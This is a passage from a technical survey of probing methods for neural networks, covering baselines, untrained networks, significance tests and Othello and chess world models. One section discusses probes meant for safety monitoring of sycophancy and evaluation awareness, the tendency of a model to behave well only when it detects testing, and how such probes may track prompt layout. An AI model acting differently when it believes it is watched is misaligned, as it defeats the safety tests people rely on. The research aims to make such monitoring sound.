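Subtracting a baseline's score from a probe's score can mislead if the activation has lost some of the information in the baseline. Suppose 90 per cent of the words in a text always have the same part of speech and the rest can have either of two, equally often. A table that assigns each word one part of speech then gets 95 per cent right. If an activation contains the correct part of speech for the ambiguous words and nothing about the others, a probe on it would score far below 95 per cent, even though the activation has exactly the information that the table lacks.

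Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, solve this by giving the probe both. If B is the baseline representation and φ the activation, they train one probe on the two joined end to end and another on B joined to a vector of zeros. The result is

score on [B; φ] − score on [B; 0].

In the example, the joint probe could reach 100 per cent accuracy, so the activation adds 5 percentage points. This measure does not penalise the activation for lacking information that B supplies.

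Hewitt and colleagues used the method to settle which of ELMo's two layers holds more information about parts of speech, a question that selectivity had reopened. They took ELMo's context-free word vectors as B and measured how much each layer lowered the probe's average log loss, in bits. With simple subtraction, the first layer scored 0.20 and the second 0.16. With conditional probing, the scores were 0.22 and 0.20. The first layer still provides slightly more, but much of its apparent advantage came from information already in the word vectors. In RoBERTa, a larger language model, the apparent loss of information about parts of speech in the later layers was limited to information already in the word vectors.

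Garg applied the method to Othello-GPT, with disc placement as B. Adding the activation lowered the linear probe's accuracy by 0.1 percentage points when the labels were black, white and empty, and raised it by 18.0 points when they were mine, yours and empty. The simpler comparison with a floor leads to the same conclusion in this case.

The baseline can also come from another trained network. Baldwin trained a copy of Othello-GPT on games in which each player usually chose the move closest to a preferred corner. A probe identified the preferred corner with up to 99 per cent accuracy. But a probe on a network trained on ordinary random games, which had no such preference to learn, reached 93 per cent. Discs cluster near the preferred corner, so a probe can usually identify it from a network's representation of the board.

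### Accuracy per square and per board

A high score per square can hide many wrong boards. Chess-GPT is a transformer trained on chess transcripts, and a linear probe on it classified 99.2 per cent of squares correctly. If errors were independent, the share of boards with all 64 squares right would be

0.992⁶⁴ ≈ 0.60.

Errors are unlikely to be independent. A probe that puts a bishop on the wrong square often makes two mistakes, one on the bishop's actual square and one on the square where the probe puts it. There are 0.51 wrong squares per board on average. If no board had more than one, only 49 per cent of boards would be fully correct, but if the errors all fell on a few boards, the figure could be as high as 99 per cent. The score per square can't distinguish these cases, so researchers should count correct boards directly.

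Baldwin gives a reason to expect related errors in Othello too. The probe's directions for neighbouring squares are similar, and an attempt to change A1 in the network's activations also changed B2. The contents of B2 weakly predict those of A1, so a probe trained for accuracy may use one square to predict the other.

The gap between a probe and an input-only baseline is much clearer when a board counts as correct only if every square is right. A rule that ignores flips gets 80 per cent of squares right but will seldom get a whole board right after the opening. This measure can be too strict, though, because a single wrong disc often doesn't change the legal moves. Nanda and colleagues looked for the earliest layer at which all 64 squares were right and found that, from about move 30, the network often had the legal moves right before that layer.

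### Probes that follow the format of a prompt

The same problem affects some probes meant for safety monitoring. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) probes for sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. A word-count classifier trained on the responses came within 0.01 to 0.03 AUROC of the probe for one model and within 0.03 to 0.08 for another. The probe in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) had a clearer advantage, as a classifier based on word statistics did significantly worse on new datasets.

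Probes for evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that someone is testing it, are particularly difficult to judge. A model that behaves well only during tests would make safety tests unreliable, and several studies have looked for this ability, typically by training a probe to separate benchmark questions from ordinary chat messages. But benchmark questions also look different, often with lettered answer options, so the probe could be detecting the layout.

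*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) separates a prompt's format from whether it is an evaluation, using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Devbunova had another language model rewrite ordinary chat messages as benchmark questions, and used opening lines from a dialogue benchmark as evaluation prompts with a casual format. The study also matched the lengths of the chat messages and benchmark questions in the standard training set. The table gives the percentage of each kind of prompt that the probe classified as evaluation.

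| Probe's training data | Benchmark questions | Dialogue benchmark | Chat messages | Chat rewritten as benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions and chat only | 98.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 94.5 |
| All four kinds | 98.5 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 7.2 |

The standard probe classified almost all the chat messages as tests when they were rewritten in the benchmark layout. Rewriting them in an academic tone without that layout had almost no effect. This is strong evidence that the standard probe relies on layout, at least for this model.

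The second row is weaker evidence that the model represents being tested. Each kind of prompt comes from its own source, and the probe's training and test prompts share those sources. The probe could therefore have learned to recognise the dialogue benchmark or the rewriting model's style. The opening lines of the dialogues also contain little to suggest a test, so the standard probe may have been right to classify none of them as evaluation. An input-only baseline trained on the same four kinds of prompt would show how much of the second row's result the text alone can explain.

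Later studies match their examples more closely. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) trains some of its probes to distinguish sentences in which a model remarks that it may be in a test from sentences of the same length and format without such a remark. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) uses 16 pairs of prompts with the same task, style and length, where one version refers to a benchmark or test and the other reads like a request for help. This matching removes layout as an explanation, but a probe could still separate the pairs by detecting words such as "test", so evidence that it detects more than these words has to come from prompts without them.

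## Untrained networks as a baseline

An input-only baseline depends on how the researcher chooses to represent the input. An untrained network supplies a representation without that choice. The researcher creates a copy of the network with random starting weights, runs the same inputs through it and fits the same kind of probe to its activations. Unlike random vectors, these activations depend on the input, but the copy has learned nothing. If the probe scores as well on the copy as on the trained network, the score is not evidence that training produced the representation.

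Probes on untrained networks often score surprisingly high. A linear probe on an untrained Othello-GPT labels up to 73 per cent of squares correctly, although Li and colleagues found that the same network's top prediction for the next move was illegal 93.29 per cent of the time.

### Why random weights preserve the input

Othello-GPT first replaces each move m with a vector e(m) of 512 numbers and adds another vector p(t) for the move's place in the transcript. In an untrained network, both vectors are random. The first attention layer then adds to each position a weighted average of the vectors at that position and all earlier ones. With small random weights, the terms in this average count almost equally. If we ignore normalisation, the activation after move t is roughly

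e(mₜ) + p(t) + (1/t) V Σᵢ≤ₜ [e(mᵢ) + p(i)],

where V is a random matrix.

A probe can separate the moves that the sum mixes together. Sixty random vectors with 512 entries are almost certainly linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. So for every square s, there is a weighted sum of the activation's entries that equals 1/t if a player has moved to s and zero if not. With 512 entries, the same weighted sum can also cancel out the other terms. A linear probe can therefore tell occupied squares from empty ones in an untrained network.

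Recovering who placed each disc is harder, because that depends on whether the move number was odd or even. The sum adds the moves and positions separately, so it doesn't record which move went with which position. The network's nonlinear steps preserve some of this pairing, but apparently not in a form that is easy to read.

A probe that labelled every empty square correctly and guessed the colour of every disc would be right on about 47 + 53/2 = 73.5 per cent of squares. Li and colleagues' linear probe scored 73.3 per cent on the first layer of the untrained network. Detecting which squares are full is therefore enough to explain its score, though the probe could instead be missing some empty squares and making up for it by getting more than half of the disc colours right.

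In principle, the activations contain much more. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove that transformer language models map different input sequences to different activations, both at initialisation and after training. They also found no two inputs with the same activation in billions of comparisons across six language models. An unrestricted probe could therefore reconstruct the whole transcript from an untrained network's activations and replay the game to recover the board. So comparing a trained network with an untrained one tests whether training made the board easier to read.

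### Early results on sentence encoders

In *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, Zhang and Bowman (2018) probed LSTMs trained on several tasks, including translation and predicting the next word, as well as LSTMs with random weights. An LSTM is an older type of network that reads a sentence one word at a time. Their probe had a hidden layer of 1,000 units and assigned each word either a part of speech, from 45 tags, or a supertag, from 1,327 tags that describe how the word combines with its neighbours. They also tested a lookup table that gave each word its most frequent tag in the probe's training data.

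The table shows the probe's accuracy in per cent for different amounts of training data. The untrained figures are for the first layer of the better of two random networks, and the trained figures are for the best network and layer.

| Task | Probe's training data | Lookup table | Untrained | Best trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | All | 89.9 | 93.8 | 97.0 |
| Part of speech | 10% | 88.6 | 90.6 | 96.1 |
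| Part of speech | 1% | 81.8 | 74.5 | 94.8 |
| Supertag | All | 71.6 | 85.4 | 93.1 |
| Supertag | 10% | 68.3 | 77.0 | 90.1 |
| Supertag | 1% | 62.3 | 62.0 | 83.9 |

With all the data, the untrained network was only about 3 points behind on parts of speech and 8 on supertags. With 1 per cent of the data, it did worse than the lookup table. Zhang and Bowman suspected that the probe was identifying the neighbouring words from the untrained activations and memorising which tags went with which combinations of words. Memorising these takes many examples, because most combinations are rare.

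To test this, they trained probes to identify a nearby word, such as the word two places back, from an activation, choosing among about 1,000 words of medium frequency. The probes were more accurate on the untrained networks than on any trained one. The trained networks' higher tagging scores therefore can't come from better access to the neighbouring words. Training had discarded some of that information and made grammatical categories easier to read.

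A trained network can also score lower than an untrained one. Networks trained to reproduce their input reached at most 93.1 per cent on parts of speech, slightly less than the untrained networks. The trained and untrained networks must also have matching architectures. A language model that read only from left to right scored 84.9 per cent on supertags, below the 85.4 per cent of an untrained encoder that read in both directions, because supertags also depend on the words that follow.

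Differences between layers also need to be compared with those in untrained networks. In Zhang and Bowman's translation networks, probes often identified parts of speech more accurately from the first layer than from the second. The untrained networks had a larger gap in the same direction, with 93.8 per cent accuracy for the first layer and 90.3 for the second, so the gap in the trained networks is not good evidence that translation training puts grammar in the lower layer.

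### Random features and reverse predictivity

Random weights can do so well because each unit in a random network computes an arbitrary nonlinear function of the input, and a weighted sum of enough such functions can approximate almost any smooth function. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026) applies this classical result to probing.

Let f(x) be a vector of d random features of an input x, and let z(x) be the property of interest, expressed as one or more numbers. Suppose that, as d grows, the product f(x)·f(x′) converges to a fixed measure of similarity κ(x, x′) between two inputs. Suppose also that each coordinate of z belongs to the family of functions generated by κ, which are roughly the weighted sums of similarities to reference inputs. Then for any error ε > 0 and any δ between 0 and 1, once d is large enough, there is with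 probability at least 1 − δ a matrix W such that

E‖W f(x) − z(x)‖² ≤ ε.

So a linear probe can in principle read z from random features to any desired accuracy. The proposition doesn't specify how large d must be, and it guarantees only that W exists, not that a researcher can find it from a limited number of examples. Its practical relevance therefore depends on how quickly accuracy rises with d.

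Kutluozen and colleagues tested this in a simulation where z is a random point in a square. A fixed random map turned its two coordinates into 256 cosine waves, the input to a small neural network. They trained some networks, together with a linear readout, to recover the coordinates, and left others untrained. In the untrained networks, a linear probe's R² was already close to 1 at a width of about 100. Linear decodability therefore could not distinguish trained networks from untrained ones beyond very small widths.

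The researchers then reversed the regression and predicted the activation from the property. Reverse predictivity is the share of the activation's variance that a linear function of z explains:

R²_rev = 1 − E‖f(x) − W_rev z(x) − μ‖² / E‖f(x) − E f(x)‖²,

where W_rev and μ give the best linear fit. If an activation has 100 uncorrelated entries of equal variance, and two of them are the coordinates of z, a probe can read z perfectly. But z explains only 2 per cent of the activation's variance, so R²_rev is 0.02.

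In the simulation, reverse predictivity stayed near 0.2 for networks with random weights, even wide ones. At a width of 1,024, it was 0.99 for networks trained with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, and 0.78 for networks trained without it. Forward R² was 1.000 for both trained networks. The researchers had expected weight decay to help, because the readout can use small weights only if the coordinates account for large differences in the activations. The top two directions made up 99.6 per cent of the activations' variance with weight decay and 25 per cent with random weights.

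These trained networks only had to represent the two coordinates they were trained to output. A network such as Othello-GPT also has to represent which moves are legal and how likely each one is, so reverse predictivity for the board could be low even if the board were perfectly readable. Kutluozen and colleagues use "linear world model" for a representation in which the property accounts for most of the variance. This is stricter than the definition used by Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, which sets no minimum share of variance. Under the stricter definition, a low score rules out a linear world model, but a high score doesn't establish one. Six pretrained vision networks had more structure than random features but fell well short of the standard.

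### Othello-GPT and Chess-GPT

The state of an Othello board is much harder to read from random features than the position of a point in a square. The table gives error rates in per cent for the probes that Li and colleagues trained to classify each tile as black, white or empty. The trained network is the one that learned from random legal games.

| Layer | Linear, untrained | Linear, trained | Nonlinear, untrained | Nonlinear, trained |
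|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.7 | 21.9 | 25.5 | 11.3 |
| 3 | 27.6 | 20.4 | 25.5 | 4.8 |
| 5 | 28.3 | 21.1 | 26.0 | 2.4 |
| 7 | 28.7 | 22.2 | 26.2 | 1.7 |
| 8 | 28.9 | 23.1 | 26.4 | 4.6 |

At layer 7, the nonlinear probe's error was 26.2 per cent on the untrained network and 1.7 per cent on the trained one. The untrained error rises slightly with depth, while the trained error falls until the seventh layer, as one would expect if the network works out the board in stages.

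The untrained columns also help to test whether the nonlinear probe, rather than the network, computes the board. If the probe could easily compute the board from the moves, it should also succeed on the untrained network, whose activations still contain them. Yet at layer 7 of the untrained network, it beat the linear probe by only 2.5 points. This is good evidence that the trained network computed much of the board, though training may also have put the moves into a form that the probe could use more easily.

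*Probing via Prompting* (2022) argues that an ideal probe should have low accuracy on a random network, since the aim is to find what the network learned in training. This standard is reasonable for properties that take a lot of computation to derive from the input, but too strict for something like whether a board square is occupied, which even a linear probe can read from a random network's activations.

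The linear columns show that this baseline can also mislead in the other direction. Li and colleagues saw only a marginal improvement from training and concluded that any internal board did not have a simple linear form. Nanda and colleagues later showed that it did, by replacing the black and white labels with "mine" and "yours". The improvement was small because, as Garg found, the linear black-and-white probe does no better than disc placement even on the trained network. A score close to the untrained baseline may therefore mean only that the researcher chose the wrong labels.

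For chess there are two sets of results. Karvonen, in *A Chess-GPT Linear Emergent World Representation*, trained linear probes to identify the contents of each square, from 13 possibilities, and to tell games by weak players from games by strong ones. The skill probe was right 66 per cent of the time on an untrained network and 89 per cent on Chess-GPT. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, reran some of the experiments with larger samples and slightly different skill thresholds. These are the accuracies in per cent for networks trained on human games:

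| Results | Layers | Board, untrained | Board, trained | Skill, untrained | Skill, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blog post | 8 | 70.8 | 98.0 | 65.8 | 88.0 |
| Blog post | 16 | 70.6 | 98.6 | 66.5 | 89.2 |
| Paper | 8 | 75.0 | 99.1 | 70.2 | 88.6 |
| Paper | 16 | 74.7 | 99.6 | 69.3 | 90.5 |

The untrained board scores look better than they are because so many squares are blank. A chess game starts with 32 blank squares and captures add more, so always answering "blank" is right at least half the time. The paper also gives F1 scores for each piece. With random weights, the eight-layer network scored 0.82 on blank squares, but only 0.49 on the player's own bishops and 0.57 on the opponent's queen. After training, it scored at least 0.97 on every piece.

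Training the network matters less for the skill probe, partly because the transcript contains clues to skill, such as the opening. The choice of task can also hide the difference between trained and untrained networks. When Karvonen first tried to predict players' exact ratings, the average error was 215 points for an untrained network and 150 for Chess-GPT. Most players in the data had similar ratings, so even a poor predictor would usually be close.

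The skill probes on untrained networks became more accurate in deeper layers, which Karvonen calls peculiar. Zhang and Bowman found a possibly related effect in untrained LSTMs. Their probes identified distant words better from the second layer than from the first, because each layer mixes in information from further away. Player skill shows in many moves spread across a game, so deeper random layers may contain more of the relevant information. Neither study tests this explanation for chess.

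### A significance test with many random networks

An untrained network's baseline score varies slightly with its random weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns the comparison with untrained networks into a significance test. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. Standard analyses found regions that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures, because the researchers had deliberately not corrected for testing many regions at once.

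For a probe, the test has five steps:

1. Choose a score, such as accuracy on held-out examples.
2. Fit the probe to the trained network and record its score.
3. Choose a way to randomise the network and draw B random networks from it.
4. Fit a new probe to each random network, with the same data and procedure, and record each score.
5. Calculate the p-value:

p = (1 + number of null scores at or above the observed one) / (B + 1).

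Adding 1 to the numerator and denominator counts the trained network among the draws. If its score came from the same distribution as the random networks' scores, it would be equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all B + 1 scores. The probability of a p-value of 0.05 or less would then be at most 5 per cent, however small B is. For example, if 3 of 100 random networks match or beat the trained one, p is 4/101, or about 0.04.

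With B random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(B + 1), which is about 0.048 for 20 networks and 0.0099 for 100. For Zhang and Bowman's two random networks it would be 1/3, even though the two differed by only 0.1 points in part-of-speech score and the best trained network scored 3 points higher. Researchers should therefore also report the size of the gap between trained and random networks. Adding more random networks usually takes little compute because they don't have to be trained.

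The paper applies the test to three tasks, using 100 random networks for each. In the first, linear probes classified film reviews as positive or negative from the average activation of each layer of BERT. Probes on every layer of the trained network were much more accurate than random guessing. But their accuracy was not statistically distinguishable at any layer from that of probes on versions of BERT with random weights, although the later layers showed a trend towards a difference.

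BERT may still represent sentiment despite this result. Even averages of random word vectors carry information about which words a review contains, and words such as "awful" are strong evidence of its sentiment. The experiment also used only 1,000 sentences, so each accuracy had a sampling error of up to 1.6 percentage points, and a small advantage from training could easily have gone unnoticed.

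The second task was part-of-speech tagging, with 500 sentences. All layers of the trained BERT again did well compared with a simple majority guess, but only the middle layers scored significantly above the random networks. Here too, much of the tagging needs only the identity of each word, which random layers preserve. In Zhang and Bowman's study, a probe trained on all the training data, using only the random word vectors, did about as well as the lookup table.

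### Randomising everything or only the blocks

In the third experiment, the researchers probed Pythia-160m, a small language model, for the latitude and longitude of places around the world. They kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent the model's input tokens, and randomised only the transformer blocks, the layers that process those vectors.

If the researcher randomises every weight, the comparison tests whether training improved the score at all. Any improvement could come entirely from the trained embeddings, which may place "Paris" near "Lyon" before the network has combined any words. If the researcher randomises only the blocks, both networks start from the same trained embeddings, so the comparison tests what the trained blocks add.

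In Pythia-160m, a probe on the embeddings alone gave an R² of about 0.45. When the embeddings passed through random blocks, R² fell to about 0.38 at the last layer. The trained model's last layers scored about 25 standard deviations above the versions with random blocks, and the paper concludes that the model learns to encode location beyond what the embeddings contain.

That conclusion needs a comparison with the embeddings (0.45) as well as the random blocks (0.38). Random blocks damage the information in the embeddings, so a trained block that passed the embeddings on unchanged would also beat them. A claim that the trained blocks compute something new should therefore require them to beat the higher baseline. A large gap over random blocks also doesn't rule out simpler cues in the input. On data from the same source, Garg's spelling baseline scored 0.61, well above Pythia-160m's embeddings.

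Randomising the embeddings would probably make less difference to a linear probe on Othello-GPT than to one on a language model. Othello-GPT's trained embeddings could record that C4 is next to C5, but any 60 linearly independent vectors already let the probe identify the moves. A language model's embeddings can contain a lot about the meaning of words, so a study should specify whether it randomised them.

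The paper also suggests randomising a single block, using partly trained copies of the network, or rotating the activations at random. Rotation is no use as a baseline for an ordinary linear probe, because a probe with weights WQᵀ on activations rotated by Q gives exactly the same answers as a probe with weights W on the original activations. Rotations are more useful for testing claims about individual units, because they mix the units together.

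### Random weights in a test for memorised text

An untrained network can even seem to have memorised text. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* uses a probe to separate texts that Pythia-70M has memorised, such as the opening of a software licence, from reworded versions. The study takes this probe's accuracy on held-out texts and subtracts the accuracy of a similar probe that tells two reworded versions apart. Neither reworded version is memorised, so the difference should measure memorisation alone.

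Averaged over the model's six layers, the difference was +0.323 for the trained model and +0.188, or 58 per cent as much, for the same architecture with random weights. Random weights contain no memory of any text, so the probe must be using differences between the texts themselves, which the subtraction did not fully remove. For example, one memorised text begins "Permission is hereby granted", while its reworded version says that permission is denied. The study instead attributes the 58 per cent to the architecture.

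The average hides a large difference between layers. With random weights, the effect was largest in the first layer, at +0.327, and fell to −0.042 in the last. In the trained model, it peaked at +0.643 in the fourth layer and was still +0.241 in the last. The study bases its claims on the deeper layers, which are more convincing evidence than the average. But the larger effect there could also arise because the trained model is better at carrying differences in wording through to those layers. A separate test addresses this more directly by matching the vocabulary of the memorised and control texts. Held-out accuracy was then between 0.59 and 0.73 across the trained model's six layers, which suggests that the effect is real but weaker than the original probe's scores implied.

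## Why beating an untrained network does not show a world model

Researchers often take a trained network's advantage over an untrained one as evidence of a world model. Written out in steps, the inference is:

1. A probe scores higher on the trained network than on an untrained copy.
2. A world model is the only difference between the two networks that could have raised the score.
3. The trained network therefore has a world model.

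Probes undoubtedly score higher on the trained Othello-GPT than on the randomised network, so the argument depends on step 2. Li and colleagues call this comparison the key one for their probe scores, but they also edit the board representation to see whether the predicted moves change.

Step 2 has a simple counterexample. Suppose training taught a network who placed each disc but nothing about flips. The network would have the wrong colour for every disc that no longer showed its original one, but it would still beat the untrained baseline. Garg's linear classifier had the same information and labelled 76 per cent of squares correctly, almost three points more than the 73.3 per cent that the best linear probe reached on an untrained Othello-GPT. If random networks vary as little as the two that Zhang and Bowman tested, this advantage would easily pass a significance test.

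Training can also raise a probe's score in ways that don't require the network to work out the current board. It changes the embeddings so that inputs with similar roles get similar vectors, which lets the probe generalise from fewer examples. It also changes the scale of the activations. If activations along the direction that carries a property become ten times as large, a probe can read the property with weights a tenth as large, which helps if the researcher penalises large weights. A trained attention layer can pick out particular earlier moves, whereas an untrained one weights them all about equally, so traces of single moves fade as the game goes on. Finally, a network that memorises its training games has to distinguish games with similar openings, which may leave more of the moves in a form the probe can read.

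### Networks trained on shuffled text

In *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis*, Sinha, Jia and colleagues (2021) trained several copies of RoBERTa, a language model that learns by filling in hidden words, on text from books and Wikipedia. One copy received normal sentences. Another received sentences shuffled so that no word kept its original position. A third received words drawn at random according to their frequency, so it could not learn which words tend to occur together. The table gives the accuracy of each copy in per cent.

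| Test | Normal sentences | Shuffled sentences | Random words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe: grammatical parent of each word | 87.0 | 79.4 | 80.1 |
| Probe: depth of the sentence's grammatical tree | 36.0 | 40.2 | 32.5 |
| Probe: tense of the main verb | 87.8 | 87.9 | 68.5 |
| Probe: singular or plural subject | 85.1 | 83.5 | 71.3 |
| Probe: whether two neighbouring words were swapped | 81.8 | 58.4 | 57.4 |
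| No probe: choice of singular or plural verb | 91.2 | 59.0 | 65.4 |

For the last row, the researchers hid a verb and checked whether the network gave the correct form a higher probability than the wrong one. Guessing would be right half the time.

Training on shuffled sentences did not change the tense score and lowered the subject-number score by less than two points. The words of a sentence usually reveal both properties in any order, since "walked" is a past form wherever it appears. But when the verb was hidden, the network trained on shuffled sentences picked the right form only 59 per cent of the time. It had learned which words go together but very little about which noun a verb agrees with. That was enough to beat the random-word network by 19 points on tense and 12 on subject number.

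Sinha and colleagues give no probe scores for a network with random weights. The random-word network is a reasonable substitute, because the two networks did about equally well on most of eight language tasks after further training on them.

On tree depth, the network trained on shuffled text scored higher than the normal one. Sentence length may explain this better than grammar does. Longer sentences tend to have deeper trees, and the probe also predicted sentence length more accurately from the shuffled network (88.3 against 78.9 per cent).

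Ravishankar, Abdou and colleagues object in *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)* (2022) that the shuffled networks still learned something about order. Sinha and colleagues shuffled the text before RoBERTa split many of the words into pieces, so the pieces of a word stayed together in the right order. Short sentences also keep some of their original neighbouring word pairs by chance. Sentence length gives another hint, because some words are more common in short sentences.

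To test whether the networks encoded word order, Ravishankar and colleagues gave a linear probe the activations of two words from a normal sentence and trained it to predict which came first. With 10,000 training examples, it was right 80 per cent of the time on the normal network, 72 per cent on the shuffled one and 50 per cent on one without position vectors. But an untrained network also adds a different vector at each position, and a probe could probably read the order from those, so this is weaker evidence than it looks. The position vectors are more convincing, because in the shuffled networks they followed a regular pattern according to distance. A small network trained on random words with no relation to sentence length lacked this pattern.

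The shuffled network also fell further behind on tasks that depend more on context, such as working out whom a pronoun refers to. It trailed by an average of 8.1 points on these, compared with 1.75 on two other tasks in the same collection. So word order matters, and the easier tests showed only part of its effect.

*Studying word order through iterative shuffling* (2021) reports that a language model can often infer a likely order from an unordered set of words, so shuffling removes less information than it appears to. Sinha and colleagues reply that the most likely order may not be the actual one. "The nurse called the doctor" and "the doctor called the nurse" contain the same words, and only their order shows who made the call. *Word Order and World Knowledge* (2024) retested the shuffled networks on word analogies and again found only slight differences from the normal network, but the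 competing explanations remain largely untested.

These objections make the shuffled network an imperfect example of a network without grammar, but the assumption in step 2 still fails. The shuffled network was weak at subject-verb agreement, yet it matched the normal network on tense and nearly matched it on subject number.

### Properties that the task does not require

A network can also represent a property that does not help with its task. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested this with networks that read two sentences and decide whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. They trained some networks only on pairs whose main verbs were all in the past tense, so tense could not help distinguish the answers, and trained others on the same number of ordinary pairs. They repeated the experiment with pairs whose subjects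 were all singular, and again with pairs whose objects were all singular.

One type of network averaged the activations of an LSTM that read in both directions. A probe identified tense with 82.8 per cent accuracy when the network had been trained on past-tense pairs and 82.9 per cent when it had been trained in the ordinary way, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The results were also close for subject number (78.8 and 79.5) and object number (75.5 and 76.1). The probe's training and test sentences used different words for the property in question, so it could not have memorised a label for each word.

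Much of this accuracy came from the GloVe word embeddings the networks started with, which already contained a lot of information about words. When the researchers started from random embeddings instead and trained on the full data set, accuracy on tense fell from 82.5 to 61.4 per cent. Comparing the usual network with one whose weights were all random would not have separated the effect of GloVe from the effect of the task.

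Even with random starting embeddings, the probe's accuracy on tense was about the same whether the training pairs were all in the past tense (63.1 per cent) or not (63.8 per cent). These figures show that a probe can read a property from a network that doesn't need it. But Ravichander and colleagues compared the figures with guessing rather than with an untrained LSTM, so they aren't evidence that training on past-tense pairs made tense easier to read.

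In an artificial version of the task, the answer depended only on whether two strings began with the same letter. The researchers inserted the letter c into a random half of the strings. A probe could identify these strings well above chance, although the letter was irrelevant to the task. The probe's accuracy fell when the researchers made the activations smaller, while the network's accuracy on the task stayed about the same. Larger networks may therefore retain irrelevant information simply because they have room for it.

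This finding applies less to an Othello board. The network only has to pass on the letter c, which is already in the input, but it would have to compute the current colour of a disc that has flipped several times, and it is unlikely to do that by accident. Incidental information is a bigger problem for properties that a few words or moves can reveal.

### Local rules in Othello-GPT

A probe on one version of Othello-GPT beats the untrained baseline but does not recover the board reliably. Li and colleagues trained this version on championship games, and its top prediction was an illegal move 5.17 per cent of the time. Their best nonlinear probe on it got 90.6 per cent of squares right, 16 points more than their best probe on the untrained network, but still got about six squares wrong on an average board. Their best linear probe on it scored 76.4 per cent, hardly more than Garg's linear classifier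 reached from disc placement alone.

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, test whether a network treats different routes to the same state alike. For example, the openings C5 C6 D6 and D6 C6 C5 lead to the same board, so a network that tracks the board should allow the same continuations after both. According to *From States to Dynamics*, Vafa and colleagues found that the championship network, unlike the one trained on random games, accepted moves after one opening that it rejected after another leading to the same board. It also produced mostly invalid games when they replaced a small share of its moves with other legal ones. Move order in expert games may reveal the players' plans, so it could affect which legal move is most likely, but it should not affect which moves are legal. Both networks beat the untrained baseline, so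 that comparison doesn't reveal the problem.

Vafa and colleagues found a similar mismatch in transformers trained on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. The networks almost always predicted a possible next turn, and their activations appeared to encode the current location. But the street map the researchers reconstructed from the networks' outputs contained streets with impossible orientations, and the networks failed at route planning when the researchers added detours.

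*OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues, 2024) argues that even the network trained on random games computes the board by combining many rules of thumb, each limited to a small part of the board, rather than by applying the rules of Othello move by move. For example, when a player moves to A4 while B4 and C4 are occupied, the network shifts its representation of B4, C4 and D4 towards that player's colour. This is wrong if the move trapped discs in another direction and left B4 or C4 in the opponent's colour, and the network then corrects the mistake only in later layers.

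*How OthelloGPT computes if a cell is mine or yours*, the case study behind this example, argues that the rule operates in every game, but only hypothesises that the network builds its whole board from such rules. Lin and colleagues can't rule out that the network has also learned a single compact algorithm.

The way the network chooses legal moves is better evidence for local rules. A move in Othello is legal when the discs form one of 1,036 patterns, such as two opposing discs in a row with one of the player's own at the end. Lin and colleagues found neurons in layers 4 to 6 that each respond to patterns for a single move. Together these neurons covered 75 per cent of all patterns with an F1 score above 0.99.

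In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) fitted small decision trees to predict each neuron's activation from the true board, the latest move and the latest flips. Trees with at most four successive questions explained more than 70 per cent of the variance for 913 of the 2,048 neurons in layer 5. They then switched off the neurons linked to one pattern. For squares outside the centre, the move that the pattern made legal fell below 1 per cent of its original probability in 7.7 per cent of cases. When a different pattern made the same move legal, this happened in only 0.76 per cent of cases. The effect was ten times as common where they expected it, but still rare, so the network must have other ways of finding legal moves.

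These trees take the board as input, so they describe how the network uses a board representation rather than how it builds one. A later post, *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model*, proposes that the attention layers copy each square's colour from earlier moves. Its author regards the results as possible mild evidence against Lin and colleagues' account, particularly their claims about individual neurons.

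A commenter on Lin and colleagues' post suggests that a transformer may be unable to do better than rules of thumb. To work out which discs a move flips, the network needs the board before that move. But each layer can use only what the layers below it computed for earlier moves. If the fifth layer completes the board, it can't use the board it completed for the previous move to work out the next one. The network therefore can't follow a 60-move game as a person would, by updating a finished board after each move.

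A network that computes the board with local rules can still have a world model as Li, Viégas and Wattenberg define it, because their definition doesn't specify how the network computes the board. If the rules together give the right board almost every time, the network approximately satisfies the definition. But a network with only some of these rules could also beat the untrained baseline, so beating it doesn't show that a network satisfies the definition, even approximately.

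### Legal play in unseen games

Othello-GPT plays legally in games absent from its training data, and whether a move is legal depends on the colours of discs along several lines. This is a better argument for a world model than the network's advantage over an untrained one. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) argues that a network which never receives the rules or the board must have internalised some regularities in the rules. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) likewise concludes that networks trained on Othello learn the game's structure and don't merely memorise patterns.

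The strongest evidence against memorisation is that the model's error rate rose only from 0.01 to 0.02 per cent when Li and colleagues removed every game that opened with C5, a quarter of the game tree, from the training data. A lookup table of training transcripts would have no entry for these games. Even if they made up only a quarter of the test set and accounted for all the errors, the model's error rate on them would be only about 0.08 per cent.

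As Li and colleagues acknowledge, some of the test boards may have occurred in training, because other openings, such as D6, C6, C5, can lead to the same position. But this overlap is no use in a table of transcripts, which needs a separate entry for each order of moves. A network could benefit from it only by treating the two sequences as the same position, which would already require some representation of the state.

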